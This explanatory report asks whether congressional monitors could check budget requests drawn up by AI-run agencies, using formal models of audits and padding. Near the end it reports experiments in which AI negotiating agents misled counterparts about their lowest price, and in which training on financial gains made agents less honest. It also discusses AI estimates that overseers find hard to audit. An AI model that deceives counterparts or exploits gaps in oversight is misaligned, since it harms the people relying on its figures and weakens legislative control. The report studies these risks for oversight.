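# Can legislatures check the budget requests of AI-run agencies?

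## How an agency's budget request is made and who checks it

In most democracies a public agency can spend only what the legislature grants it. Every year the agency asks for a sum and gives its reasons. Its staff run the service, pay the bills and have some idea of which costs they could cut, while the legislators who decide on the sum know mostly what the agency has told them. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. In the United States, four bodies, which this report calls the monitors, do most of the checking that narrows the gap for agency budgets: the staff of the congressional appropriations committees, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general.

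All four developed around agencies where people work out the costs. AI systems may do that work instead. Whether the monitors could still check the result depends a good deal on which parts of a request they see, and when.

### The request for fiscal year 2027

Work on a US federal budget starts about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins, according to *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, that means work started around the spring of 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, usually starts the process by giving agencies planning guidance, and sometimes a ceiling. For fiscal 2019, it told agencies to stay at or below the level the previous year's budget had already planned for them.

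Each office in the agency draws up its own estimate. Managers one level up review it, send back a decision, hear any appeal and merge the approved amounts into a larger request. This process repeats at every level up to the head of the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*. Departments therefore already face a milder version of Congress's problem, because a bureau knows things about its costs that its department does not.

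Agencies' finished requests for fiscal 2027 were due at OMB on September 8, 2025, according to OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025), part of Circular A-11, the manual that OMB reissues every year. The package opens with a statement from the agency head. OMB's *Section 51—Basic Justification Materials* (2025) lists what follows: a written justification covering every program, the full cost of each program "where possible", a comparison of costs with benefits, and reasons for any large change in staffing. OMB may also want workload analyses, unit costs and productivity trends. The timing makes accurate estimates difficult, because in early September 2025 the agencies had not yet closed their books for fiscal 2025 and were estimating what services would cost as late as September 2027.

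OMB's program examiners then have about twelve weeks to review the request. They can ask the agency for more information or hold hearings with it, and their recommendations go to the OMB director and the president. Around the end of November, OMB tells each agency what it may ask for, a step called "passback". An agency can appeal, but only for a short time. OMB's database for the 2027 budget locked on January 6, and OMB tells agencies to start entering the passback figures without waiting for the result of an appeal.

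OMB probably learns more about an agency's costs than any other outsider, but it works for the president and reviews each request to fit it to the president's policies. What it learns also stays inside the executive branch. Under OMB's *Section 22—Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025), agencies may not give Congress the justifications they gave OMB, and officials who testify may not reveal what their agency first asked for. If a bureau wanted $120 million and OMB allowed $100 million, the committee sees only the $100 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission is an exception. By law it must send its request to the committees at the same time as to OMB, which *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022) calls bypass authority. Most agencies must keep their original requests confidential, and the newsletter Notes on the Crises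 (2026), following the legal scholar Eloise Pasachoff, counts this confidentiality among the ways OMB steers agency policy.

The law requires the president to submit a budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, but sets no penalty for missing the deadline. In 2026 the deadline was February 2. The White House released a top-level summary on April 3, with the detail to follow, according to *White House Releases FY2027 Presidential Budget Request* (2026) by Akin, a law firm that follows appropriations. Akin expected House appropriators to begin marking up their bills (amending and voting on them in committee) in mid-April, about two weeks after the totals came out.

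The budget justification is the document that matters most to the committees. Each agency writes its own, often hundreds of pages long, for the appropriations subcommittees that handle its money. It describes every program activity in far more detail than the president's budget does. Appropriators shape its format by writing instructions for next year's justification into the reports on this year's bills. Agencies must also list the recommendations from GAO and their own inspector general that have been open for more than a year, with the status of each. OMB clears the whole document before it goes to Congress and wants at least five working days to do so. Agencies then post it online within two weeks of sending it to Congress. OMB encourages them to publish the summary tables as machine-readable files, but these leave out the long explanatory text, which contains most of the reasoning.

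According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Agency Justification of the President's Budget* (2025), the explanations of proposed changes in budget justifications often concentrate on increases and decreases in spending. This focus is sensible because Congress has to decide on the changes, but an agency that has overspent on the same activity for ten years may have less to explain than one asking for something new.

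Each chamber has twelve appropriations subcommittees, one for each regular spending bill. They hold hearings on the requests, their staff meet agency officials, and then they write the bills. All twelve bills are supposed to become law before October 1, but in 2026 none did. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that by late November the House had passed three and the Senate none, and that the Senate committee had released the texts of its bills only that month. A stopgap law, signed on September 2, kept agencies running at roughly the previous year's levels until December 11. Days before that deadline, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable. Such delays give committee staff more time with the requests, but by then the estimates in them are more than a year old. On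 the usual calendar, OMB has also just finished passback for fiscal 2028 by that point.

Once an appropriation becomes law, OMB releases the money in portions, usually by quarter or by project. The agency signs contracts and pays salaries, and the Treasury pays the bills. An agency head who finds that the agency has broken its spending limits must report it to the president, Congress and the head of GAO. A full audit of fiscal 2027 can come only after that year ends on September 30, 2027, and by then the agency's request for fiscal 2029 should already be at OMB. Auditors can catch a padded estimate, but probably only after Congress has voted on the next budget.

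### What each monitor does and does not do

Appropriations staff are the only monitors whose ordinary job is to go through a request line by line before the vote. They work for the members who write the spending bills, and the same committees watch how agencies use the money afterwards and can control it in detail. The joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 defense spending, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, requires the Pentagon to ask before moving more than $15 million into or out of a budget line, or more than 20 percent of a procurement or research line if that is less. If an agency will not answer questions, the House Appropriations Committee can authorize a subpoena by majority vote under its rules.

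Committee staff lack a measurement of cost that does not come from the agency. The clearest recent case is Golden Dome, the missile defense program that the president ordered in January 2025. After Congress provided $23 billion for it in a separate law, the Pentagon declined to give the defense subcommittees complete budget details, including a schedule, cost measures and a final design. The appropriators wrote that they "were unable to effectively assess" the resources going to parts of the program. They ordered a spending plan within 60 days and a separate justification volume from fiscal 2028 onward. This is an extreme example, because the program was new and its money came from outside the annual process, while most budget lines have years of past spending to compare against. But staff can review any request line by line only if the agency provides that level of detail.

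Congress set up CBO in 1974 to have budget figures that did not come from the president. CBO estimates what bills would cost, and each year it reworks the president's budget using its own economic assumptions. Its estimates typically show how a change in law would affect federal spending. For example, it estimated that new limits on how states tax health care providers would save the federal government $191 billion over ten years. For an ordinary agency appropriation, the bill itself sets the amount, and CBO estimates only how quickly the agency will spend it. It does not normally consider whether a passport office needs $100 million or could manage on $85 million, and it does not audit agencies. Its director, Phillip Swagel, told senators in 2026 that it already receives far more requests for cost estimates than it can meet, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps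 last year's drama*.

GAO is Congress's audit office. Its staff examine how agencies spend public money, evaluate whether programs work and investigate particular failures. Congress largely decides what they examine. Its requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, according to *Fiscal Year 2027*, the testimony of GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026). GAO also issues opinions on appropriations law, such as whether an agency has used money for a purpose Congress did not approve, and it can go to court when the executive branch withholds funds that Congress has granted. But the executive branch does not regard GAO's legal opinions as binding, and agencies can leave its recommendations open for years, which is why Congress makes them list the old ones in their budget justifications. A committee can ask GAO to look into a pending budget request, but GAO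 does not have to review every request before the vote, and most of its work concerns programs that already have their money.

Under a 1978 law, an inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both the agency head and Congress. Inspectors general do not run programs and have no duty to approve the agency's budget request. However, their own funding goes through the agency they inspect. The inspector general sends an estimate to the agency head, who then proposes a figure for the office. The justification material must include both figures and any comments the inspector general has on the difference. OMB keeps all of this confidential until the president's budget goes to Congress, and some of it afterwards.

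None of the four monitors has the standing job of confirming, before Congress votes, that an agency has asked for the amount its service needs. Committee staff review the request before the vote, but they work from the agency's own figures. GAO and the inspectors general can investigate the basis for those figures, usually too late to affect the budget in question.

### Three things an agency may know better

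An agency knows three kinds of things about its own costs, and some are much easier for the monitors to find out than others. For example, an imaginary benefits office might decide a million claims a year and spend $60 million doing it.

The current cost of the service, $60 a claim, is the easiest of the three figures to check because payrolls, contracts and invoices document it. It can still be hard to check if the office shares its building and computers with three other programs, because someone has to decide how much of the rent belongs to claims. The words "where possible" in OMB's instruction on full cost suggest that some agencies cannot work out this figure even for themselves.

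If the office ran the service well, it might cost $48 a claim. The difference, $12 million a year, is slack, the part of a budget above what the service would cost if produced efficiently. Managers may have a good idea of where the slack lies, or they may never have tried to find out. No invoice shows it, so an outsider has to infer it, for instance by comparing similar offices or following the cost per claim over time. Agencies may have to give OMB the unit costs and productivity trends needed for such a comparison, but Congress does not get to see the submission that contains them.

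The service's results also matter, since the office may decide its million claims quickly but get a tenth of them wrong, or pay people the program was never meant to help. Congress receives some information about results because budget justifications must include a performance plan with goals and measures, but the agency has considerable influence over which measures are used. OMB's 2025 revision of the circular dropped a separate evidence submission that agencies used to send with their budgets, though it still tells them to draw on evaluations of their programs.

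Keeping the three questions separate matters because a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all of them. Auditors could confirm every dollar of the $60 million and give the office a clean report even though $12 million of it was slack. If a committee somehow learned the $48 figure and cut the budget to match, the office might meet the new target by deciding claims carelessly.

### AI-run agencies

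An AI-run agency is a public agency in which AI systems do most of the costing and planning and produce most of the budget request, while people approve the results. This definition deliberately excludes agencies whose analysts only use a chatbot to tidy the prose of a budget justification. No agency is yet known to meet it, so any conclusions about AI-run agencies must be inferred from theory or from evidence about similar cases.

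The request could still follow its current legal path, in which the agency head signs the opening statement, OMB cuts the figure and clears the justification, and officials testify. But one AI system, or several copies of it, could do the earlier work at every level of the agency, where offices now spend months drawing up estimates and arguing over them with the level above. Fewer people would then have worked out the figure themselves or debated it with a colleague. OMB requires witnesses to give Congress "frank and complete answers", but an official who only approved the estimate could comply honestly and still be unable to explain where a figure came from.

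The present rules call for little disclosure of the models behind an agency's estimates. For new legislative proposals, and at OMB's discretion, agencies' confidential submissions to OMB include a discussion of any models used for the estimates. OMB's general instructions don't call for that discussion in the budget justifications that Congress reads.

Could the four monitors check an AI-run agency's budget request with their current powers and calendar? How much would it help if they used AI to read, test and question the request? The answers may differ for what a service costs, what it could cost and what it achieves.

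## Formal models of a legislature that does not know an agency's costs

A committee that works from an agency's own figures has to guess what the service costs. Since the early 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied this problem with formal models, small sets of equations in which an agency and a legislature each pursue a stated goal. None of the models describes Congress well. They are useful mainly because building one requires stating what each side knows and can do. A reader can then change one assumption, such as the price of an audit, and work out the effect.

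### Niskanen's budget-maximizing agency

The economist William Niskanen published the model that started this literature in 1971, in the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. The political scientists Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restate it in a few lines of algebra. Suppose an agency carries out Q inspections a year. The legislature values them at

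B = aQ − bQ²

and would pay up to that amount. Each further inspection is worth a little less to it than the last. The inspections cost

C = cQ + dQ²

so each further one costs a little more. Only the agency knows C. It also knows how much the legislature would pay, and it picks the largest budget that covers its costs.

Let a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The legislature would pay at most 2,500, for 50 inspections, but those would cost 3,500. The agency can carry out at most 40, for which the budget and the cost are both 2,400. Society would do best with 20 inspections, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, a surplus of 800. The next 20 add 800 in value but 1,600 in cost, which eliminates the surplus.

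An auditor would find no waste in how this agency carries out inspections, because it does each one at the lowest possible cost, but it does too many of them. Slack appears in Niskanen's model when costs rise more slowly. With d = 0.2, the agency can do 50 inspections for 1,500 and collect 2,500, leaving slack of 1,000. The legislature gets no net benefit in either case.

### Legislators who also act

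Miller and Moe found the legislature in Niskanen's model very odd. It tells the agency the most it would pay for each quantity and then lets the agency choose, although real legislatures make the final choice. They kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximizing agency, but their committee pays a flat price per unit and decides how many units to buy. The result then depends on which side must reveal its terms first.

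If the committee reveals its demand, the agency knows how many inspections the committee will buy at every price, and it quotes the price that brings in the most money. In the example, that price is 50 per inspection. The committee buys 25 inspections for 1,250, although they cost the agency only 1,125. They are worth 625 more to the committee than it pays.

Suppose the committee conceals its demand and requires the agency to list how many inspections it could deliver at each price. An agency that cares only about the size of its budget does best to promise as many as each price will cover, so the committee can learn the agency's true average cost from the list. The committee then picks 20 inspections, pays the 800 they cost and keeps the full surplus of 800.

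Even the committee that reveals its demand does far better than Niskanen's legislature, because the agency must quote a flat price per unit. Otherwise, an agency that knew the committee's demand could quote a separate total for each quantity, just below the most the committee would pay, and again take nearly the whole surplus. Miller and Moe concluded that crude rules of thumb protect a committee even when it adopts them out of ignorance.

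Niskanen answered the objection that no legislature is so passive by arguing that members who badly want a service join the committee that oversees it, and the committee then gives the full legislature a yes-or-no choice. Miller and Moe tested this argument too. They found that Niskanen's result returns when the committee is extremely keen and a middle group of legislators values the service as society does, whether or not the committee conceals its demand. With a moderately keen committee, the overspending is smaller. If the middle group cares little about the service, the legislature may buy too little of it. In all these cases, how much harm the agency can do by hiding its costs depends on how the legislature organizes itself.

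Miller and Moe also argued that zero-based budgeting and similar schemes help an agency extract more money because they make policymakers spell out what they want. They may be right that policymakers have a reason to conceal their demand, but a legislature that holds hearings, publishes reports and votes in public will find it hard to conceal much. Congress came close to fully revealing its demand when it funded Golden Dome before appropriators had complete budget details. Miller and Moe accept that an agency learns something about demand from every final decision, though this information becomes outdated as members and issues change.

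### Monitoring and penalties

Miller and Moe's committee can shape the agency's answer but cannot check it. Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985), in *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority*, gave the legislature a monitoring system. In their model, as Gill (1995) describes it in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, the legislature can judge an activity, such as buying tanks, better than its result, such as national security. The agency submits a price per unit of the activity and decides how far to falsify it. The legislature decides how closely to monitor the agency, and closer monitoring costs more. Officials caught falsifying the price suffer a penalty that does not come out of the budget.

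In this model, even imperfect monitoring reduces deception, whether or not the legislature conceals its demand. An agency head who dislikes risk will also deceive less if the legislature makes its demand or the penalty harder to predict. But Gill reports that when the environment becomes more uncertain, heads who enjoy risk become more cautious, while some who avoid risk deceive more.

Some agencies have no reason to exaggerate their costs. In the inspection example, raising the price from 50 to 60 would cut the committee's purchase from 25 to 20 and the agency's budget from 1,250 to 1,200. An agency in that position may prefer to quote a low price and sell more. Monitors who look only for padding could miss a program whose costs the agency has understated to get it approved.

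How large must a penalty be? Suppose an agency pads its request by x, the legislature audits with probability q, and an agency that it catches loses the padding and suffers a further penalty F. Padding pays only if

(1 − q)x > qF

Auditing one request in five is enough to make padding unprofitable if the penalty is four times the padding. If each audit costs 20, the legislature spends an average of 4 per request and gets unpadded figures.

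If every agency is honest, the legislature has no reason to carry out the audits, because each one costs money and finds nothing. A legislature that decided each year whether to audit would skip the audits, and the padding would return. In a 1987 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen turned to penalties that a legislature commits itself to in advance, which avoids this problem if the commitment holds. A law requiring audits of a random fifth of requests could make it hold. Congress has no such law for pending budget requests.

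The penalty also has to hurt the officials who padded the request. If the legislature punishes an agency by paying it less than its service costs, much of the harm falls on the people who use the service, and legislators know this when they decide whether to carry out the punishment.

### Banks's model of requests and audits

*Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (Banks 1989) drops the penalty and the advance commitment. The legislature decides on each request as it comes and audits only when the audit is worth its cost. These assumptions give the legislature fewer tools and are probably more realistic for Congress.

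The legislature wants one service, which it values at v. The service's total cost is c, which is not the coefficient c in Niskanen's formula. Only the agency knows c, and the legislature believes every value from 0 to v is equally likely. The agency sends a request r. In the closed procedure, the legislature can pay r, reject the request and go without the service, or spend k on an audit that reveals c and then pay exactly c. If an audit shows that the agency padded its request, the agency loses only the padding.

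Suppose v = 100 and k = 20. If the legislature could tell from a request that the service cost c, paying would leave it with v − r and auditing would leave it with v − c − k. The two are equal when

r = c + k

The agency pads its request by exactly k. The legislature would always audit a request padded by more than that, and it would never audit one padded by less, so the agency could safely ask for more. If k is 20, an agency whose service costs 30 asks for 50.

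Something must stop this agency from asking for 60 and passing itself off as one with a cost of 40. The legislature has to pay higher requests less often. Call p(r) the probability that it pays a request r without an audit. The agency's expected slack is p(r)(r − c), and at the best request the gain from asking for a dollar more exactly offsets the greater risk of an audit:

p(r) + p′(r)(r − c) = 0

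Since r − c = k, the probability falls at the constant rate 1/k. It starts from certainty at r = k, because nobody would spend 20 to check a request of 20 or less. This gives

p(r) = e^(−(r − k)/k)

or, in terms of the agency's true cost, e^(−c/k). For the agency with a cost of 30, the probability is e^(−1.5), about 22 percent. It gets 50 in those cases and 30 in the other 78 percent, when the legislature audits. Its expected budget is about 34.5.

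The pattern breaks down near the top, because an agency with a cost of 90 would have to ask for 110 and the legislature will never pay more than 100. Agencies with costs above some cutoff c′ therefore all ask for v, and the legislature can no longer tell them apart. Their average cost is (c′ + v)/2. The cutoff lies where auditing one of them would just break even:

v − (c′ + v)/2 − k = 0, so c′ = v − 2k

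In the example, c′ is 60, and agencies with costs from 60 to 100 all request 100. Their costs average 80, so an audit costs 20 and saves 20 on average. The legislature pays these requests without an audit about 2.5 percent of the time. It pays requests of 80 without an audit twice as often, so an agency with a cost of exactly 60 gains as much on average from requesting 80 as from requesting 100.

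Banks derives predictions of this kind using a refinement of sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each side's plan is a best reply to the other's, and the legislature's beliefs fit the requests it sees. The refinement limits what the legislature may conclude from a request that no agency would send in equilibrium.

After every request, the legislature would do just as well by auditing, so its expected gain is the same as if it audited every request. That gain is the service's value of 100, minus an average cost of 50 and an audit cost of 20, which leaves 30. In general, the gain is v/2 − k, which falls to zero when the audit cost k reaches k* = v/2. In this example, if an audit costs 50 or more, every agency asks for 100 and the legislature gains nothing from the service.

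The legislature therefore does no better by reading the requests than by ignoring them and auditing every agency, even though it can work out the exact cost behind any request up to 80 by subtracting 20. If it used this knowledge and always paid a request of 50, agencies with lower costs would start asking for 50 too.

Padding accounts for little of the loss. The legislature would gain 50 on average with perfect information, but gains 30 at k = 20. Of the 20 it loses, 4 goes to agencies as slack and 16 pays for audits, because it audits four requests in five. This assumes that it audits requests of 100 when it does not pay them, though it could equally well reject them. Such a legislature could find that about four in five final budgets matched the true cost and conclude that it was wasting money on audits.

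In Banks's open procedure, the legislature can answer a request with a counteroffer, which the agency then accepts or refuses. In the closed procedure, the legislature is more likely to pay a low request in full, which gives agencies a reason to ask for less. The open procedure removes that reason, because if a request revealed a cost of 30, the legislature would counter with 30, leaving the agency with no gain. Every agency, whatever its costs, would prefer to send the request that brought the highest counteroffer. In equilibrium, requests therefore carry no information about costs, and the legislature ignores them.

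The legislature can still either audit every agency or make a counteroffer. Auditing brings an average gain of 50 − k. A counteroffer of 50 brings a gain of 50 whenever the service costs less than that, which happens half the time, so its average gain is 25. No other counteroffer does better. For example, an offer of 60 would bring a gain of 40 in 60 percent of cases, or 24 on average. The legislature therefore audits if k is below k** = v/4 = 25 and otherwise offers 50.

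| Audit cost k | Closed procedure: request for a service costing 30 | Closed procedure: legislature's expected gain | Open procedure: legislature's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 50 or more | 100 | 0 | 25 |

When audits are expensive, the legislature benefits a lot from being able to make a counteroffer. However, agencies with costs above 50 refuse the counteroffer, so half the time the legislature goes without a service worth more than it costs.

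Congress is closer to the open procedure, because appropriators can write any amount into a bill. But an agency cannot really turn down an appropriation. If it gets 50 for a service that costs 70, it will more likely deliver less of the service, or deliver it badly, and the committee may not find out for years. In Banks's model, the legislature knows when it has not received the service.

Real audits can also fail. Suppose an audit reveals the true cost with probability λ and otherwise leaves the legislature to pay the request. Its expected saving is then λ times the padding that the legislature suspects, and it is worth the money if

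λ(r − expected cost) > k

The legislature should audit when the request exceeds the expected cost by more than k/λ, where k is the price of an audit and λ is the probability that it works. At k = 20, that threshold is 20 for a perfect audit, 25 for one that works 80 percent of the time and 40 for one that works half the time. Halving the reliability of audits therefore raises the threshold as much as doubling their price. Much of the argument about AI in oversight is about whether it would raise or lower k and λ.

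The rule covers a single request, given what the legislature already believes about costs. It is harder to say how agencies would change their requests in response, and a proof of the full equilibrium exists only for λ near 1. The formulas for perfect audits cannot simply be applied to audits that fail too often. In the example, with k = 20 and λ = 0.9, the highest request that still identified an agency's cost would be about 78. To stop lower-cost agencies from copying it, the legislature would have to pay it in full only 8 percent of the time. But even if the legislature audited that request every time, 10 percent of the audits would fail and the agency would get the full 78.

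### How much depends on the assumptions

Niskanen assumes that officials want the largest possible budget, however they spend it. Miller and Moe's favorable result for concealed demand depends heavily on this assumption. If officials care about slack instead, they have a reason to quote more than their average cost even when they know nothing about demand. In the inspection example, the committee would then buy only about 13 inspections and gain 533 instead of 800. In 1975 Niskanen assumed a more complex set of motives. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had proposed a model in which officials spend part of their budgets on things other than output, and Niskanen later listed them among the critics who most influenced him.

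Banks's closed procedure is less sensitive to whether officials want a larger budget or more slack. An audit leaves the agency with exactly its cost, c, so the request that gives it the largest expected budget also gives it the most expected slack. The result still assumes that officials want one or the other.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want either very much. When a budget grows, most of the extra money often goes to contractors, grant recipients or junior staff, while senior officials get more to manage. In Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, senior officials prefer interesting work in a small unit close to the centre of power, and they will give up routine operations to get it. Such officials might accept a large cut to their budget without objecting and still overstate the cost of the policy unit they wanted to keep. A committee that checked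 only the agency's total budget would see the cut and miss the overstatement.

Some officials also care about their agency's mission. *Use it or lose it*, a paper on budgets that expire at the end of the year, models an official who dislikes wasteful last-minute spending and works harder during the year to avoid it. Such an official has less reason to build up slack, but might still pad a request to get more money for the mission. The models therefore show reasonably well how far an agency could exploit the legislature's ignorance of its costs, but they are much less useful for predicting what a particular agency will try to do.

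These models also assume that the agency is the only supplier and, apart from audits, the only source of cost figures. According to Gill's summary, Conybeare argues in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that an agency is less inclined to overcharge if others could provide the same service, and is in a stronger position if its equipment and experts have no use elsewhere. Miller and Moe likewise found that competition among public agencies moves the outcome toward the one reached when the committee conceals its demand, unless the committee is extremely keen on the service. Few federal agencies have a direct competitor, but a committee can get some of the same information by comparing an agency's regional offices.

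In *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information* (Banks and Weingast 1992), interest groups tell politicians, without charge, how a regulatory agency is performing. Politicians foresee that agencies will exploit their private information and design them with this in mind, but the agencies end up serving organized interests. When a legislature reviews a budget request, outsiders are likely to be more help in detecting poor service than in detecting excess cost. People who wait six months for a permit will complain, but they have no way of knowing that the permit office could do the same work for a fifth less money.

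#### More than one overseer

In Banks's model, the legislature is a single decision-maker, but a US agency answers to subcommittees in both chambers and to other committees. Gailmard's *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making* (2002) studies an agency with two overseers. Both can see a project's cost, but neither can tell how much of it the agency could have avoided. Either can buy an audit, and both learn what it finds.

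The overseers may then audit too little, because each hopes that the other will pay. If knowing the truth is worth 100 to each and a perfect audit costs 120, the audit is worthwhile for the pair, but neither will buy it alone.

More reliable audits can leave two overseers worse off. Suppose an audit costs 20 and works 70 percent of the time, and each overseer gains 100 if either one's audit works. If one overseer audits, the other can expect to gain 21 from a second audit, because the first fails 30 percent of the time and the second would then succeed 70 percent of the time. That is slightly more than the audit costs, so both audit, and their joint gain after costs is 142. If reliability rises to 75 percent, a second audit adds only 18.75 for the overseer who pays for it, so only one audits and the joint gain falls to 130. It does not return to 142 until reliability reaches 81 percent.

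These numbers are illustrative, but Gailmard proves that such a drop occurs for a range of audit costs. Gailmard also finds that making oversight a bigger part of a committee's job widens the range of costs at which committees audit too little. GAO, which Congress's committees already share, should reduce the problem because no committee has to pay for all of an audit that helps the others, though someone still has to request the audit.

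The pair in the example would gain 147.5 at 75 percent reliability if both kept auditing. They lose only because each decides alone whether to audit. The result is therefore not a reason for Congress to want worse audits, but a legislature that buys better tools also needs to decide who will use them.

#### Budgets that come round every year

In Banks's model the agency makes only one request, so an audit that costs 20 must save more than 20 in that budget to be worthwhile. If a service costs the same for five years, however, one audit can remove the padding from five budgets, and padding of more than 4 a year is enough to justify it. Counting only one year's savings therefore understates the value of an audit. But officials have a stronger reason to hide a newly discovered lower cost, or not to look for savings at all, if they expect the legislature to hold them to that cost for years.

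Jonathan Bendor and Terry Moe built a multi-round model in the mid-1980s, which Gill summarizes. It has 101 legislators who want to be reelected, an agency that enforces regulations, and interest groups that gain or lose from enforcement. Each year the budget can rise or fall by up to 10 percent. If an interest group complains that the agency did less after its budget rose, legislators step up oversight, which then fades until the next complaint. When the agency wants slack as well as money, its output falls, legislators who favor enforcement raise its budget to restore output, and the agency learns that doing less gets it a larger budget.

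When Bendor and Moe added oversight, the agency in their model learned to avoid it, and enforcement settled at a level that reflected the strength of the interest groups and was lower than the best level for society. This result is more hopeful than Niskanen's, and the legislators reach it without learning the agency's true costs. But it depends on people outside the agency noticing when output falls, which is much easier for some services than for others.

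#### What happens if the legislature refuses

In Niskanen's model, and in Miller and Moe's, the agency gets no budget at all if the legislature rejects its proposal. The legislature would therefore lose a great deal by refusing, which gives the agency much of its power. In practice, funding often continues at last year's level, as it roughly did under the stopgap law of September 2026.

Gill describes Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 analysis of this, in which voters choose between a proposal and a fallback level of spending. The better the fallback is for the voters, the less the proposer can get out of them. In the inspection example, suppose that last year the agency carried out 10 inspections for 300. They were worth 900, so the legislature gained 600, and it will reject any new budget that leaves it with less. The agency can now get at most 1,500 for 30 inspections, compared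 with 2,400 for 40 when the fallback was zero.

Last year's budget therefore protects the legislature this year if it was efficient, and the agency if it was padded. Suppose a service costs 30 and last year's budget for it was 55. If the legislature rejects this year's request and passes a stopgap at last year's level, the agency keeps its 25 of slack without having to justify it. To get the 25 back, the legislature has to pay for an audit or cut the budget without knowing how much it can safely cut.

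## Theoretical arguments about AI on both sides of the budget

A legislature that audits requests one at a time should audit any request that exceeds the expected cost by more than k/λ, where k is the cost of an audit and λ is the chance that it works. AI could change both numbers, possibly in opposite directions. Nobody has measured either one for an AI-run agency, so researchers have to infer the effect from theoretical models. Experiments in which AI systems bargained or cheated in other settings help with parts of that inference.

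### Cheaper audits that fail more often

Much of k is reading time. To test a budget justification of several hundred pages, committee staff have to compare it with earlier ones, past spending, and any findings from GAO and the inspector general. An AI system could probably do much of that comparison quickly and cheaply. It could do less to reduce other parts of k, such as the months an agency may take to hand over its records.

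An AI-run agency could meanwhile lower λ. When a human analyst estimates that a service costs $60 a claim, an auditor can ask for the spreadsheet and the supplier's quote. An AI system might instead get the figure by simulating the agency's caseload from its own files. An auditor with no other data could only rerun the simulation on the same files, which would reproduce any error in them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory, the study of how one party controls another that acts for it, to AI in public administration. They argue that AI widens the usual information gap because even technically trained administrators find it hard to audit how most of these systems reach a decision.

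The table's top row shows an audit that costs 20 and works 80 percent of the time. The last column gives the legislature's expected net gain from auditing a request it suspects is padded by 30.

| Audit cost k | Reliability λ | Threshold k/λ | Net gain if suspected padding is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 50 | −4 |

If AI halves both the cost and the reliability of audits, the threshold stays at 25. A committee would be no more willing to audit than before, and each audit would be worth half as much to it.

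The committee could spend the savings on a second audit whenever the first one failed. If the two audits fail for unrelated reasons, then at k = 10 and λ = 0.4 this raises the chance of success to 64 percent and the net gain to 3.2, with an average total cost of 16. If both fail because the agency's data are wrong, the second audit wastes another 10.

AI could also raise λ. A system that prepares estimates can log every source, assumption and calculation it uses, which few human budget offices would have the patience to do. Monitors with access to the system could change one assumption, such as staff turnover, and see how the total changed. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that tamper-evident records make AI output easier to verify. The logs would show how the agency reached its figure, but not whether the input data were right. Under present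 rules, Congress has no general right to see even a description of the models behind a budget justification, so whether λ rises or falls may depend on those rules as much as on the technology.

### Inferring what the legislature will pay

In Miller and Moe's model, the committee does best by hiding how much it would pay. This works only if the agency cannot work out the committee's demand some other way, and an AI-run agency could read every hearing transcript, committee report and recorded vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026) describes how language models can turn such scattered records into representations of politicians' views. It also points out that politicians shape these records strategically, and that a roll-call vote may show party discipline or control of the agenda instead of what a member thinks. An agency would probably find it easier to predict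 which programs a subcommittee likes than how much it would pay for them.

Even correctly guessing the other side's limit might not help a negotiator. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI systems haggle over groceries. In some trials the seller knew the most the buyer would pay, while the buyer knew only a range for the seller's lowest price. Game theory predicts that such a seller will capture most of the gain from the trade. With all five models, the seller got less than half, from 28 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 to 42 percent with Qwen3.5-9B. The sellers tended to mislead buyers about their own lowest price but still made concessions toward the buyers' low offers.

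Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in simulated car sales with ten terms to settle. When only the seller had a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had a list. The models' written reasoning showed that informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early, so their problem was failing to use the information. The final deals depended much more on the first price proposed than on what either side valued. That result is less reassuring for legislatures, because the agency proposes the first figure in a budget.

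Both experiments used general-purpose models, and training can change the result. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents on their financial gains, the agents became better at bargaining and less honest. Training buyer and seller together produced deals that favored the seller and reduced the total gain. An agency would have to deliberately train its system this way, or buy one from a company that had.

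In Banks's auditing model, the agency already knows the most the legislature would pay, yet audits still protect the legislature. An AI system that could predict Congress's demand perfectly would therefore leave the value of audits in this model unchanged, though it would remove the protection of a committee that relied on keeping its demand secret.

### More requests than staff can read

Writing a budget request takes people months, which limits how long it can be and how often the agency can revise it. An AI-run agency could send a separate justification for every field office and a fresh version after every hearing. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to produce work faster than people can check it across the economy. In their model, the cost of producing work falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, so checkers have to sample and set priorities.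 The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise expects AI agents to be costly to monitor if they work at superhuman speed and scale.

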